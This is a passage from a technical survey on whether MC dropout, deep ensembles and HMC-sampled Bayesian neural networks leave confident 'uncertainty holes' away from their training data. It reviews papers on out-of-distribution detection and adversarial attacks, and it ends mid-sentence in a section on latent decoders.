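Foong and colleagues confirmed the result by training a dropout network with 50 hidden units directly to reproduce a variance curve with a bulge. The closest it came was an almost constant variance. When they fitted networks to two separate clusters of points, HMC gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than at them, while dropout was as confident in the gap as at the data. Both methods used the same kind of network, so dropout's confidence in the gap comes from the approximation.

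The theorem does not apply to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the number that multiplies a random weight is the output of a smaller network, so it can be large in the gap and small at the data. Foong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently large dropout network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training may not find them.

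In their experiments, it usually didn't. They compared dropout's standard deviation with that of an infinitely wide Bayesian network. Such a network is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, so exact inference is possible. Between the clusters, dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. They also started variational training from approximations that already had the right bulge, and training removed it. The training objective is therefore at least part of the cause, as Smith and Gal's explanation would suggest.

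This can make dropout worse than random choice for deciding which points to label. Foong and colleagues ran active learning on a dataset of 11,934 measurements with 14 inputs each, starting with five labelled points and adding the most uncertain remaining point at each of 50 steps. With one hidden layer, the typical error was 0.69 when dropout chose the points and 0.22 when they were chosen at random. With three layers, dropout did slightly better than random choice, at 0.38 against 0.43. With exact inference in the infinitely wide one-layer network, choosing the most uncertain points gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choice.

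The theorem is less restrictive for classifiers, because MI can rise even if the variance of the scores doesn't. Suppose the score gap between two digits is 10 at one cluster, 0 halfway and −10 at the other, and varies by 2 either way across the passes. At both clusters, the passes are nearly certain and agree. Halfway, half the passes have a gap of 2 and the other half a gap of −2, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an MI of 0.47 bits. This is compatible with Smith and Gal's finding that MI peaks when one digit fades into another. If both clusters belong to the same class, the gap may stay at 10 throughout, so the passes agree in the middle too.

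The theorem proves that dropout's uncertainty can fail to rise where training data is missing, even in a very simple setting. It does not explain the holes on the digit maps, because those mostly lie outside the data, and few garbage images lie exactly between two real ones in a space of 784 pixels.

### Pooling several training runs

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether separate training runs restore the missing uncertainty. They trained networks on noisy curves with inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, leaving a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, so Theorem 2 did not apply.

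A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network fitted by sampling both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's uncertainty was almost the same everywhere, whether the network was trained on 15, 50 or 150 points. In a two-dimensional version with a circular gap, dropout gave a constant variance even though its errors inside the circle were large.

Training four networks from different random seeds produced four different curves, each with an almost constant band of uncertainty around it. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled predictions from different seeds, the band widened in the gap and at the ends, much as it did for the Bayesian models. The formula for the pooled variance explains why. If network $m$ has mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$ across its own passes, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $M$ means, then

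$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{pooled}}=\frac1M\sum_m\sigma_m^2+\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose every network has a standard deviation of 0.1. Near the data their means agree, so the pooled standard deviation is also about 0.1. In the gap the means might be −0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, which raises it to 0.39. All the increase comes from the second term, the differences between training runs.

Pooled networks trained without dropout came even closer to the shape of the Bayesian models. This suggests that separate training accounts for most of the improvement and that dropout adds little. That is hard to reconcile with the larger gaps Gal and Smith saw on the map of their deterministic ensemble, but a single plot of a one-dimensional regression problem is too little evidence to settle the question for image classifiers.

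### Votes far from the data

Beyond the data, one can work out what an ensemble does from the behaviour of its members. Far enough along almost any ray, an ordinary ReLU network becomes certain of one class, as Hein and colleagues proved. Each of the $M$ members then gives one class a probability of almost 1 and the others almost 0, so averaging the predictions amounts to counting votes. If $n_c$ members choose class $c$, then

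$$\text{confidence}\to\max_c\frac{n_c}{M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{MI}\to-\sum_c\frac{n_c}{M}\log_2\frac{n_c}{M}$$

In this limit, each member's own entropy goes to zero, so MI equals predictive entropy. The table lists every possible split among five members. The last column gives each split's probability if the members independently pick one of ten classes at random.

| Votes | Confidence | MI (bits) | Probability with random votes |
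|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.45% |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.90% |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.37 | 7.20% |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.52 | 10.80% |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.92 | 50.40% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 30.24% |

Votes of 3, 1 and 1, for example, give a confidence of 0.6 and an MI of 1.37 bits, or 0.95 nats. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, an ensemble of up to ten members produces a hole only when the vote is unanimous, since nine votes out of ten do not exceed the threshold. If five members voted at random among ten classes, they would all agree once in 10,000 cases. With two classes, they would agree once in 16, so holes should be more common in classifiers with few classes.

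Each dropout pass is also a ReLU network, with some units missing, so its prediction turns into a vote. But the passes share their weights, and their votes are far from independent. Suppose the score gap in favour of a 2 grows by 0.3 per unit of distance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across the passes. At a distance of 10 the gap is 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and at a distance of 100 it is 30 with a standard deviation of 10. The variance has grown a hundredfold, yet if the growth rates follow a normal distribution, 99.9% of the passes still vote for a 2. A large variance in the scores therefore doesn't prevent a hole unless some passes favour a different class.

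Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a more general result about this limit. Their Theorem 1 covers a set of ReLU networks, such as ensemble members or dropout passes. If one input coordinate grows without bound while the others stay fixed, then confidence, predictive entropy, MI and the variance of the class probabilities all approach fixed values. The theorem applies when, in the last linear region each network reaches, the matrix that converts inputs into scores has no zero entries, so every input coordinate affects every class score.

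The fixed values need not indicate low uncertainty. An ensemble whose votes split 3, 1 and 1 keeps an MI of 1.37 bits however far the input moves, so a detector could flag the input at any distance. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, but for an ensemble this does not follow from the theorem alone. Whether an ensemble can do so depends on how often its members agree, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final values relate to their diversity. For a single network, they prove that confidence goes to 1 if the growing coordinate affects every class score at a different rate.

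Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the theorem on a small two-class dataset of two interlocking half-moons. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large areas of constant uncertainty that stretched away from the data. These areas were less obvious in an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ. But they plotted MI for the anchored ensemble and the variance of the class probabilities for the ordinary one, so the choice of measure may explain part of the difference.

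Pixel values are bounded, so neither the voting formula nor Theorem 1 holds exactly for images. Strong features can still make every member's prediction almost certain within the valid range, and counting votes is then a good approximation.

### Why members agree more often than chance

Real votes are correlated because all the members learn from the same images. If thicker lines in one place make a digit more like a 2, every member learns this and may extend the pattern to smears with far too much ink there. Suppose that, in a fifth of all directions, each member independently has a 90% chance of choosing the same digit. Five members then agree in 59% of those directions, so about 12% of all directions have holes, compared with 0.01% if votes were random. Doubling the ensemble to ten still leaves agreement in 35% of those directions. Extra members therefore help much less where the training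 data lead them all to the same answer.

Results on fooling images are consistent with this. Nguyen and colleagues compared two MNIST networks, which both gave the same label with high confidence to 27% of the images. Labels chosen at random from the ten classes would match 10% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an exact formula for the disagreement between models that fit a fixed training set perfectly. Their variance at a new input $x_\star$ is

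$$\alpha^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $P_N x_\star$ is the part of the input that lies in directions the training data leave undetermined. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance without any change in the data. Young therefore regards the disagreement as leftover noise from the start of training, on a scale that the practitioner happens to choose.

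A linear digit classifier shows how this can create holes. The corner pixels of MNIST images are black, with a value of 0, so the weights attached to them have no effect on the training loss and keep their random starting values. The members will therefore disagree about an image with bright corners. They are more likely to agree about a smear of strokes in the centre, even though it doesn't look like a digit, because training has adjusted the weights for those pixels. Weight decay can also remove the disagreement about the corners, because it shrinks the unused weights towards zero in every member.

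*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also questions whether ensemble disagreement measures a lack of data. Earlier experiments found that disagreement closely tracks how much a larger model would improve the prediction, and the paper's theory supports this. In the theory, disagreement matches conventional uncertainty only if the features are also assumed to be Gaussian.

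The architecture can also make members more alike. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks for data that form a graph, such as sensors linked by roads. Independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Averaging the members improved the log loss by less than 3%, even when the inputs shifted and errors grew. The paper links this partly to smoothing. An ensemble of such networks would expose few holes, whatever the random seeds.

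### When disagreement shrinks in large models

Fellaji and Pennerath found that larger networks disagree less, even though they can fit the same data in more ways. They trained networks with two hidden layers of various widths on training sets of various sizes, and measured MI for ensembles of ten networks and for dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, MI fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where the researchers had expected a peak. Accuracy did not fall with size, so a failure to learn does not explain the low MI.

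They also tested whether MI could distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. For ensembles trained on MNIST, images of clothing always had a higher average MI than digits, although the difference shrank as the networks in the ensemble got larger. For those trained on CIFAR-10, house numbers had a lower average MI than test photographs when large networks were trained on few images and when small networks were trained on many. In both cases, the detection AUC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

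Fellaji and Pennerath did not map confidence on the unfamiliar images, so the low MI may not mark holes in the sense used here.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied a case where the cause of the collapse is clear. Suppose we train many networks, divide them into groups and treat each group's average as a single model. The total MI is the MI between groups plus the average MI within them, just as for pooled dropout networks. As the groups get larger, each group's average approaches the same expected prediction, so the MI between groups goes to zero. For example, suppose half of all networks are certain that a smear is a 2 and the other half are certain that it is a 7. The MI between single networks is 1 bit. Groups of 100 networks each give a 2 a probability of roughly 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the MI between groups is only about 0.007 bits.

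The average over all the networks doesn't depend on how one groups them, so its confidence is still about 0.5 and its entropy about 1 bit. There is therefore no hole, even though MI has collapsed. The smear would be visible in predictive entropy but not in the MI between groups.

Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, with sizes ranging from one network to 12. As the groups grew, MI on house numbers moved towards zero and detection slowly got worse. The decline in detection was modest, but Kirsch notes that it was as large as the difference between the best methods and simple baselines.

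Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside wide networks. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, so a wide network may act as a hidden ensemble, and an ensemble of wide networks as an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from one wide MNIST network by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their MI was almost as high as that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. Kirsch considers this consistent with the hypothesis but not proof. The selection procedure rewarded differences between the subsets, so it may have created some of the disagreement.

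Kirsch also appeals to the theory of infinitely wide networks, and states that they all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights. This is too strong for the usual set-up. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the function that such a network learns under squared loss as

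$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+Q(x)\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big)$$

Here $f_0$ is the random function the network computes before training, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and their targets, and $Q(x)$ determines how much each training example affects the prediction at $x$. At a training input, the correction cancels $f_0$ exactly, so all members agree. Where the training examples have little effect, $Q(x)$ is small and much of $f_0$ remains. The members can therefore still disagree far from the data, even at infinite width.

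In a finite network, $Q(x)$ also depends on the random starting weights, which adds another source of disagreement. The variance from this source shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the width. If every network started from a function that is zero everywhere, only this source would remain, and disagreement would vanish as width goes to infinity. Kobayashi and colleagues derived these results for squared loss, but classifiers normally use cross-entropy. Still, width alone does not have to make ensemble members identical.

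Recent measurements on language models show that disagreement between ensemble members declines gradually rather than suddenly as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this disagreement in predictions of the next piece of text, using models from several public families and some smaller ones of their own. A tenfold increase in model size reduced disagreement by 17% to 37%, depending on the family, while the errors that all members shared fell by 32% to 53%. Disagreement therefore made up a larger share of the avoidable error in larger models, although this share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text can be.

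They call the shared errors invisible because comparing the members cannot reveal them. An uncertainty hole is an extreme case, in which every member makes the same confident prediction. A smaller share of invisible error is encouraging, but the averages come mostly from ordinary web text, so there could still be many holes on more unusual inputs that the averages don't show. Members disagreed more on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, which is what we would hope for on less familiar text.

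### Better detection with less disagreement

MI can fall without making unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, MI fell on both digits and clothing as the networks became wider, but the AUROC for separating the two rose slightly.

This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a narrow ensemble has an MI between 0 and 0.2 bits on digits and between 0.1 and 0.5 on clothing. A wide one might have an MI below 0.02 on digits and between 0.015 and 0.1 on clothing. The wide ensemble's values are much lower, but its ranges for digits and clothing overlap less. A threshold of 0.2 carried over from the narrow ensemble would miss all the clothing.

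Ensembles can also improve detection for reasons unrelated to disagreement. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows percentages averaged over the nine sets. The last column is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where lower is better.

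| Uncertainty measure | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0 | 62.1 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 88.2 | 58.0 |
| Expected entropy of the ensemble | 88.1 | 57.5 |
| MI of the ensemble | 83.5 | 78.8 |

The ensemble did better than a single network when it used entropy and worse when it used mutual information. Expected entropy doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, yet it worked as well as predictive entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain this by treating each network as a separate detector of unfamiliar images. The detectors make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes.

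MI did badly because each network was already uncertain on its own about most of the unfamiliar photographs. This uncertainty limits how much the networks can disagree, so MI stays low. These photographs are not in holes, since a single network's high entropy already flags them.

The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs selected because an existing network classified them confidently. MI was the best measure on this set. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member was more confident on these images, so the members could disagree more strongly. Of the nine sets, ImageNet-O is the most like a collection of images from uncertainty holes, so MI's result on it should count more than MI's poor average when deciding whether to check disagreement.

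## Whether exact Bayesian inference leaves no holes

Dropout leaves holes that separately trained networks partly close. Gal and Smith blame such holes on approximate inference and expect exact inference to leave none. They write that HMC does not have the holes they found with dropout, and conclude that Bayesian networks need better inference techniques. They base this on a theorem about idealised networks and on experiments with small networks sampled by HMC.

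### The theorem about idealised networks

The theorem covers two-class classifiers whose output $p(x)$, the averaged probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. A prediction counts as confident if $p(x)$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$. Gal and Smith suggest $\epsilon=0.1$.

They assume a perfect fit, meaning that no training image carries both labels and every network in the average gives each training image's label a probability of exactly 1. By continuity, all inputs in a small ball around each training image then get the same confident prediction.

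They also assume that the networks are built so that their predictions don't change under any transformation that preserves the correct label probabilities, such as a small shift of a digit. The proof can then treat all the transformed copies of a training image as training images, each with its own ball. Without this assumption, the theorem would also hold for a useless model that rejects everything except near-copies of its training set. The standard example is the dataset from the 2018 paper *Adversarial Spheres*, in which each class fills the surface of one of two concentric spheres. A rotation-invariant network needs only one training point per sphere to classify both spheres completely.

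The last premise requires MI to exceed $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction of $\epsilon$, everywhere outside the balls. For $\epsilon=0.1$ this threshold is 0.47 bits, so if each sampled network is certain of its own answer, more than a tenth of them must disagree with the rest at every such point.

The proof is now short. An input inside a ball gets the label of the training image at the centre. For an input outside the balls,

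$$H[p(x)]\ge \mathrm{MI}(x)>H(\epsilon)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \epsilon<p(x)<1-\epsilon$$

so the prediction is not confident. Neither a garbage image nor a slightly perturbed digit can then get a confident wrong answer.

This argument is circular when applied to holes, because the uncertainty premise already rules out confidence everywhere outside the balls. The proof adds only the inequality between MI and entropy. The theorem shows what would follow if a network had no holes, but it doesn't show that exact inference produces such a network.

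No continuous classifier trained on both classes can satisfy the premise as literally stated. Inside a ball around an image of class 1, $p$ is above 0.9, so by continuity it is at least 0.9 at the edge. But the outer edge of the balls counts as outside, where $p$ must be below 0.9. Requiring a predictive entropy of at least $H(\epsilon)$, instead of an MI above it, would fix this. The premise would then be just that no prediction outside the balls is confident.

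Gal and Smith write that their theorem is not an existence proof, that its uncertainty premise cannot hold for every architecture, and that some models may become uncertain too slowly or not at all. They consider it a question for experiments whether real networks come close to meeting the theorem's conditions.

### Manifold MNIST and the attacks on HMC

To test whether uncertainty rises away from the data, Gal and Smith built Manifold MNIST, a dataset whose density they could calculate at every point in a latent space. They trained a variational autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on MNIST, kept the codes of the digits 0, 1 and 4, and placed a small Gaussian bump on each code. The sum of the bumps gives the density. They drew 5,000 codes from this density and decoded them into training images.

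They then sampled a LeNet classifier with HMC and measured its MI on a latent grid. MI was low where the density was high and rose as the density fell. This is the hoped-for pattern, and it is stronger evidence than a map of only the distance to the nearest code. But even a strong correlation could still have holes as exceptions, and Gal and Smith don't report confidence on the grid. The same decoder also produced both the training images and the grid images, so the test covers only a two-dimensional sheet in a space of 784 pixels. As they acknowledge, some of the training images are ambiguous shapes between two digits, which breaks the no-ambiguity premise.

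They also used the momentum iterative method to attack an HMC network and a deterministic one, and added random noise of the same size as a control. The table gives the share of test images whose label changed and the average entropy after the attack.

| Largest change per pixel | Network | Changed by attack | Changed by noise | Entropy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
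| 0.1 | Deterministic | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | HMC | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | Deterministic | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At the larger size, the attack changed more labels than noise did, by 94 percentage points for the deterministic network but only 9 for HMC. The deterministic network also gave its wrong answers with nearly full confidence, while the HMC network's confidence fell. But noise changed 23% of the labels under HMC and only 3% under the deterministic network. Exact inference seems to have made the classifier more sensitive to random changes, a weakness that later work also found.

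### The role of the architecture and the prior

Exact inference can leave a model with no uncertainty anywhere. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* A model can represent only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generated the data. Once the data have settled which one, the exact posterior puts all its weight on that function, so the model is certain both near the data and far from them.

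Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but their architecture can still make predictions far from the data depend on predictions near it. Consider a ReLU network with two classes, A and B, and no biases. Multiplying every pixel by $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha$. If networks holding 98% of the posterior probability assign a training image to A, the same networks assign the magnified image to A too, and each becomes more certain as $\alpha$ grows. The averaged confidence tends to 0.98 and MI to 0.14 bits. This hole is in the exact posterior, so a better sampler would not remove it. Biases weaken the dependence, and bounded pixel values limit how far an image can be magnified, but the example still refutes the general claim that exact Bayesian inference leaves no holes.

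Henning and colleagues looked for the effect in regression, where infinitely wide networks become Gaussian processes and exact inference is possible. A Gaussian process has a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, a function that determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice is the RBF kernel, $k(x,x')=e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2}$, where $\ell$ is a length scale. With a single training point $x_1$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance is

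$$1-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

For $\sigma^2=0.02$, this is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at $2\ell$. Uncertainty starts high everywhere, and each training point lowers it only nearby.

The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, and doesn't measure the distance between them. With 50 training points on two concentric rings, the RBF kernel gave high uncertainty in the empty centre and between the rings, but the infinite ReLU network did not. Finite ReLU networks sampled with HMC behaved much like the infinite ones, so the missing uncertainty does not come from a poor approximation.

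D'Angelo and Henning (2021) extended this to classification in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They sampled small two-class networks with HMC, and the ReLU networks again gave similar predictions in some regions without data. Predictions varied more there among networks with cosine or RBF units. Gal and Smith had already noted that a network with sine units behaves like a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, so both groups agree that the architecture matters, but Gal and Smith expected ReLU networks to become uncertain away from the data.

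The prior over the weights also matters. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same network to the same one-dimensional data with two Gaussian priors. One prior had the same variance at any layer width, and the other had a variance that shrank as the layer got wider. The network fitted the data well with both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. We cannot use the data to choose between two priors if they lead to the same predictions wherever there are data.

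These are toy problems with one or two inputs, but D'Angelo and Henning also tried pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images per pair and labels of −1 and 1. They used exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network and examined flat two-dimensional slices of pixel space. The points with the lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits. This is close to a hole search, but they treated the task as regression, so the output isn't a class probability. A prediction can have low uncertainty and still be near 0, halfway between the two labels.

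The RBF kernel did not detect unfamiliar images especially well either. Some of them were closer to a training digit, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were, so no length scale could include all the test digits and exclude all the unfamiliar images. A prior that works on a two-dimensional example may therefore fail on images unless its distance measure suits them.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. In their example, the true function is periodic. A periodic kernel gave a test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, but it stayed confident far beyond the data. That confidence is justified if the function really repeats. It becomes a problem when the model extends a pattern to inputs that have no right answer, as a digit classifier does with a smear.

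### A sphere problem with a better prior

Prior knowledge does not always reduce a model's uncertainty. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) used the two-sphere dataset in 500 dimensions with 1,000 training points. Their model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which is simple enough that slice sampling, a relative of HMC, can sample the posterior accurately. They then searched the spheres for the point where the model gave the wrong class the highest probability.

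| Method | Average probability of the correct class | Worst probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Single fitted model | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Posterior sampling, prior that favours similar weights | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Accurate inference clearly helped here. The single model and the ensemble were confidently wrong somewhere on the spheres, while posterior sampling gave the wrong class a probability of at most 0.558, below the 0.9 threshold. When Bekasov and Murray drew a fresh set of posterior samples, the wrong class got only 0.205 at the same points, so part of the remaining error came from using a finite number of samples. A newly trained ensemble repeated the first ensemble's errors almost unchanged, giving the wrong class 0.957.

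The last row uses a prior that lets all 500 weights share a common mean. The true boundary is a sphere, so the weights should be about equal, and this prior makes that easy to learn. It improved both the correct predictions and the worst case. Gal and Smith wanted invariances built into the architecture, and this prior does something similar by favouring equal weights without requiring them.

But Bekasov and Murray searched only on the spheres. In a typical direction, a point ten times as far from the centre as the outer sphere lies outside nearly every plausible boundary, so the sampled models would agree that it belongs to the outer class. Posterior sampling would then leave a hole there under either prior, because the model cannot represent a point as belonging to neither sphere.

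### Unfamiliar and corrupted images

In larger networks, HMC detects unfamiliar images about as well as ensembles, or slightly better. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 TPU chips to run HMC on a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, then used the network's confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from images of house numbers. The AUROC was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for a deterministic ensemble. When the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-100 photographs, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.857 and 0.853. A specialised method based on distances in feature space scored 0.991 on house numbers and 0.882 on CIFAR-100. HMC would probably have scored higher if near-exact inference removed all overconfidence on unfamiliar images.

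A Bayesian treatment may matter more when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian and four deterministic detection scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. With 5,000 or fewer training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, the Bayesian scores did better than their deterministic counterparts. This is consistent with the prior having more influence when there are few data, but better average detection does not rule out holes.

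HMC did badly when the test photographs were corrupted. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC network was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network, although HMC was more accurate on clean images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a fully connected network, the training data don't determine some weights, such as those attached to the black corner pixels of MNIST, so the posterior for these weights is the same as their prior. HMC therefore keeps drawing them at random, whereas weight decay shrinks them to zero.

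Suppose that a hidden unit has 100 such weights with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and that a corrupted image raises all 100 pixels to 0.5. The unit's input then changes by a different random amount in each sampled network, with a standard deviation of $0.1\times0.5\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that the same happens in any direction of pixel space in which the training images don't vary. Convolutional networks have a version of the problem too, because it arises in the small patches that their filters take as input. This problem may be why plain noise changed so many labels in Gal and Smith's HMC experiment.

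This hurts accuracy but helps in a search for holes, because exact inference keeps the disagreement about bright corners that weight decay can remove from an ensemble. As with ensembles, the benefit is probably smaller for smears of strokes in the centre.

As a remedy, they gave the first-layer weights a prior with covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training pixels, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Under this prior, weights vary little in directions where the data don't vary. Accuracy on corrupted images improved considerably, though not for every corruption. But the prior works by removing the disagreement that would have flagged bright corners as unfamiliar. The experiments measured accuracy under shift, so they don't show how much the prior weakens detection.

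### Stronger attacks on HMC networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined published claims that Bayesian networks resist adversarial attacks. One was Smith and Gal's result on cats and dogs, where the MI of a dropout network detected attacked photographs much better than entropy did. Feng and colleagues found that the code leaked information between test images through the normalisation layers, cropped the noisy control images wrongly, and applied the softmax twice, which weakens an attack. After they corrected these errors, detection was no better than chance and MI had no advantage over entropy. The original detection figures should therefore no longer count as evidence for MI.

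Earlier work by other groups reported that an HMC network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under an iterative attack. The network's scores were so large that the calculated gradients were often exactly zero, so the attack had no direction to follow. Rescaling the scores and fixing the other errors reduced accuracy to 2.19%.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks and attacked them with 40 gradient steps and a maximum change of 0.3 per pixel. On MNIST, the HMC network's accuracy fell from 99.26% to 0.57%, and a deterministic network's fell from 99.34% to 1.10%. They found no significant difference between Bayesian and deterministic networks at smaller perturbations either.

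This is hard to reconcile with the 0.32 success rate that Gal and Smith reported for HMC. Feng and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, which used different training images, but a difference in the attacks may help explain the gap. Gal and Smith calculated each gradient from one newly sampled network. Feng and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten sampled networks before calculating the gradient, so each step targeted the average prediction, which is what the classifier uses. They consider this the stronger kind of attack.

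Another test of theirs is closer to a search for holes. They mixed digits with an equal number of clothing images and changed only the clothing images, to lower the network's entropy on them. They then discarded the most uncertain images step by step and averaged the accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction on clothing as wrong. A perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that discards all the digits first 12.5%.

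| Inference method | Clothing unchanged | Clothing attacked |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| MC dropout | 83.9% | 20.0% |

HMC resisted the attack much better than dropout, which supports the view that approximation makes the problem worse. But it still scored slightly below random rejection, so the attacked clothing images tended to have entropy as low as that of real digits. An accurate MNIST network is nearly certain about most digits, so it was probably also confident about many of these clothing images. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that HMC leaves no holes. It comes from one network with about 100,000 weights and a search with full access to the model, and it doesn't show how large the confident regions are.

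### HMC as a reference

HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that one can never be sure of having taken enough. A common check compares several independent runs. If they have converged, the variance of the pooled samples should be barely larger than the variance within a single run. Izmailov and colleagues found good agreement for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, even though some of the weights had clearly not converged. Agreement on these familiar images does not guarantee agreement on smears, so the check should be repeated on the decoded grid points for a hole map.

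Even a fully converged HMC map describes the posterior for only one architecture, prior and training set. If HMC is uncertain about a smear and a dropout network with the same architecture and a comparable prior is confident, the approximation is the likely cause, and better inference should help. If both are confident, better inference will not help, because the model itself extends its training labels to that smear. Agreement with HMC therefore measures how closely an approximate method matches the chosen model's posterior. Someone still has to look at the decoded image to judge whether the confidence is justified.

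## Where the grid misleads and what to use when it is too large

A confident prediction on a meaningless image is a fault of the classifier, whatever tool produced the image. A latent map also suggests where such images lie, how far they are from the training data and how much space they fill, but these conclusions depend on the autoencoder and can be wrong.

### What the decoder can draw

The grid tests the classifier only on images the decoder can produce, which form a two-dimensional surface in image space. A map with no holes shows that the classifier is not confident about this decoder's malformed digits, but it could still be confident about static, shoes or letters. Encoding and decoding some images of clothing can show how much the map leaves out. If a shoe comes back as a blurry 8, the map contains no information about shoes.

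The opposite error is a false hole, where a code far from all the training codes decodes into an ordinary digit. The decoder is also a neural network, and its training does not determine its output far from the training codes. Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) note in *Latent Space Oddity* that one cannot generally expect useful extrapolation there. The output may be nonsense, but it may also be a bolder version of the nearest 1, in which case a confident prediction of 1 is correct.

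Some decoders also output a standard deviation for each pixel, but it does not reliably show where the decoder is extrapolating. Arvanitidis and colleagues found that it was sometimes high and sometimes low in regions without data, because the network that computes it had no training data there either.

Disagreement between several decoders is more informative. Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, trained one encoder with several decoders, updating a randomly chosen decoder on each batch of images. They decoded the same code with every decoder and averaged the standard deviations of the pixels. On three classes of MNIST digits, this disagreement generally grew with distance from the training codes. They suspect it still understates the uncertainty, because all the decoders are trained on the same images. If every decoder produces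 the same clean 1 at a distant code, the code is probably a false hole.

One can also re-encode the decoded image and see where the new code falls. Glazunov (2025, *Towards Robust Deep Learning*) found that unfamiliar images mostly receive codes in empty parts of the latent space. (The thesis calls these gaps between codes "holes", but they are not uncertainty holes.) A decoded image whose new code lands inside the cluster of 1s is therefore likely to be a 1. Because there are exceptions, this check is enough reason to look at the image but not to discard it. Możejko and colleagues made looking easy by printing the decoded images next to their map.

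### Distance between codes and distance between images

The decoder stretches some parts of the latent space and compresses others. Let $g$ be the decoder and $J_z$ its Jacobian at the code $z$, the matrix of rates at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. A small step $\Delta z$ changes the image by a distance whose square is

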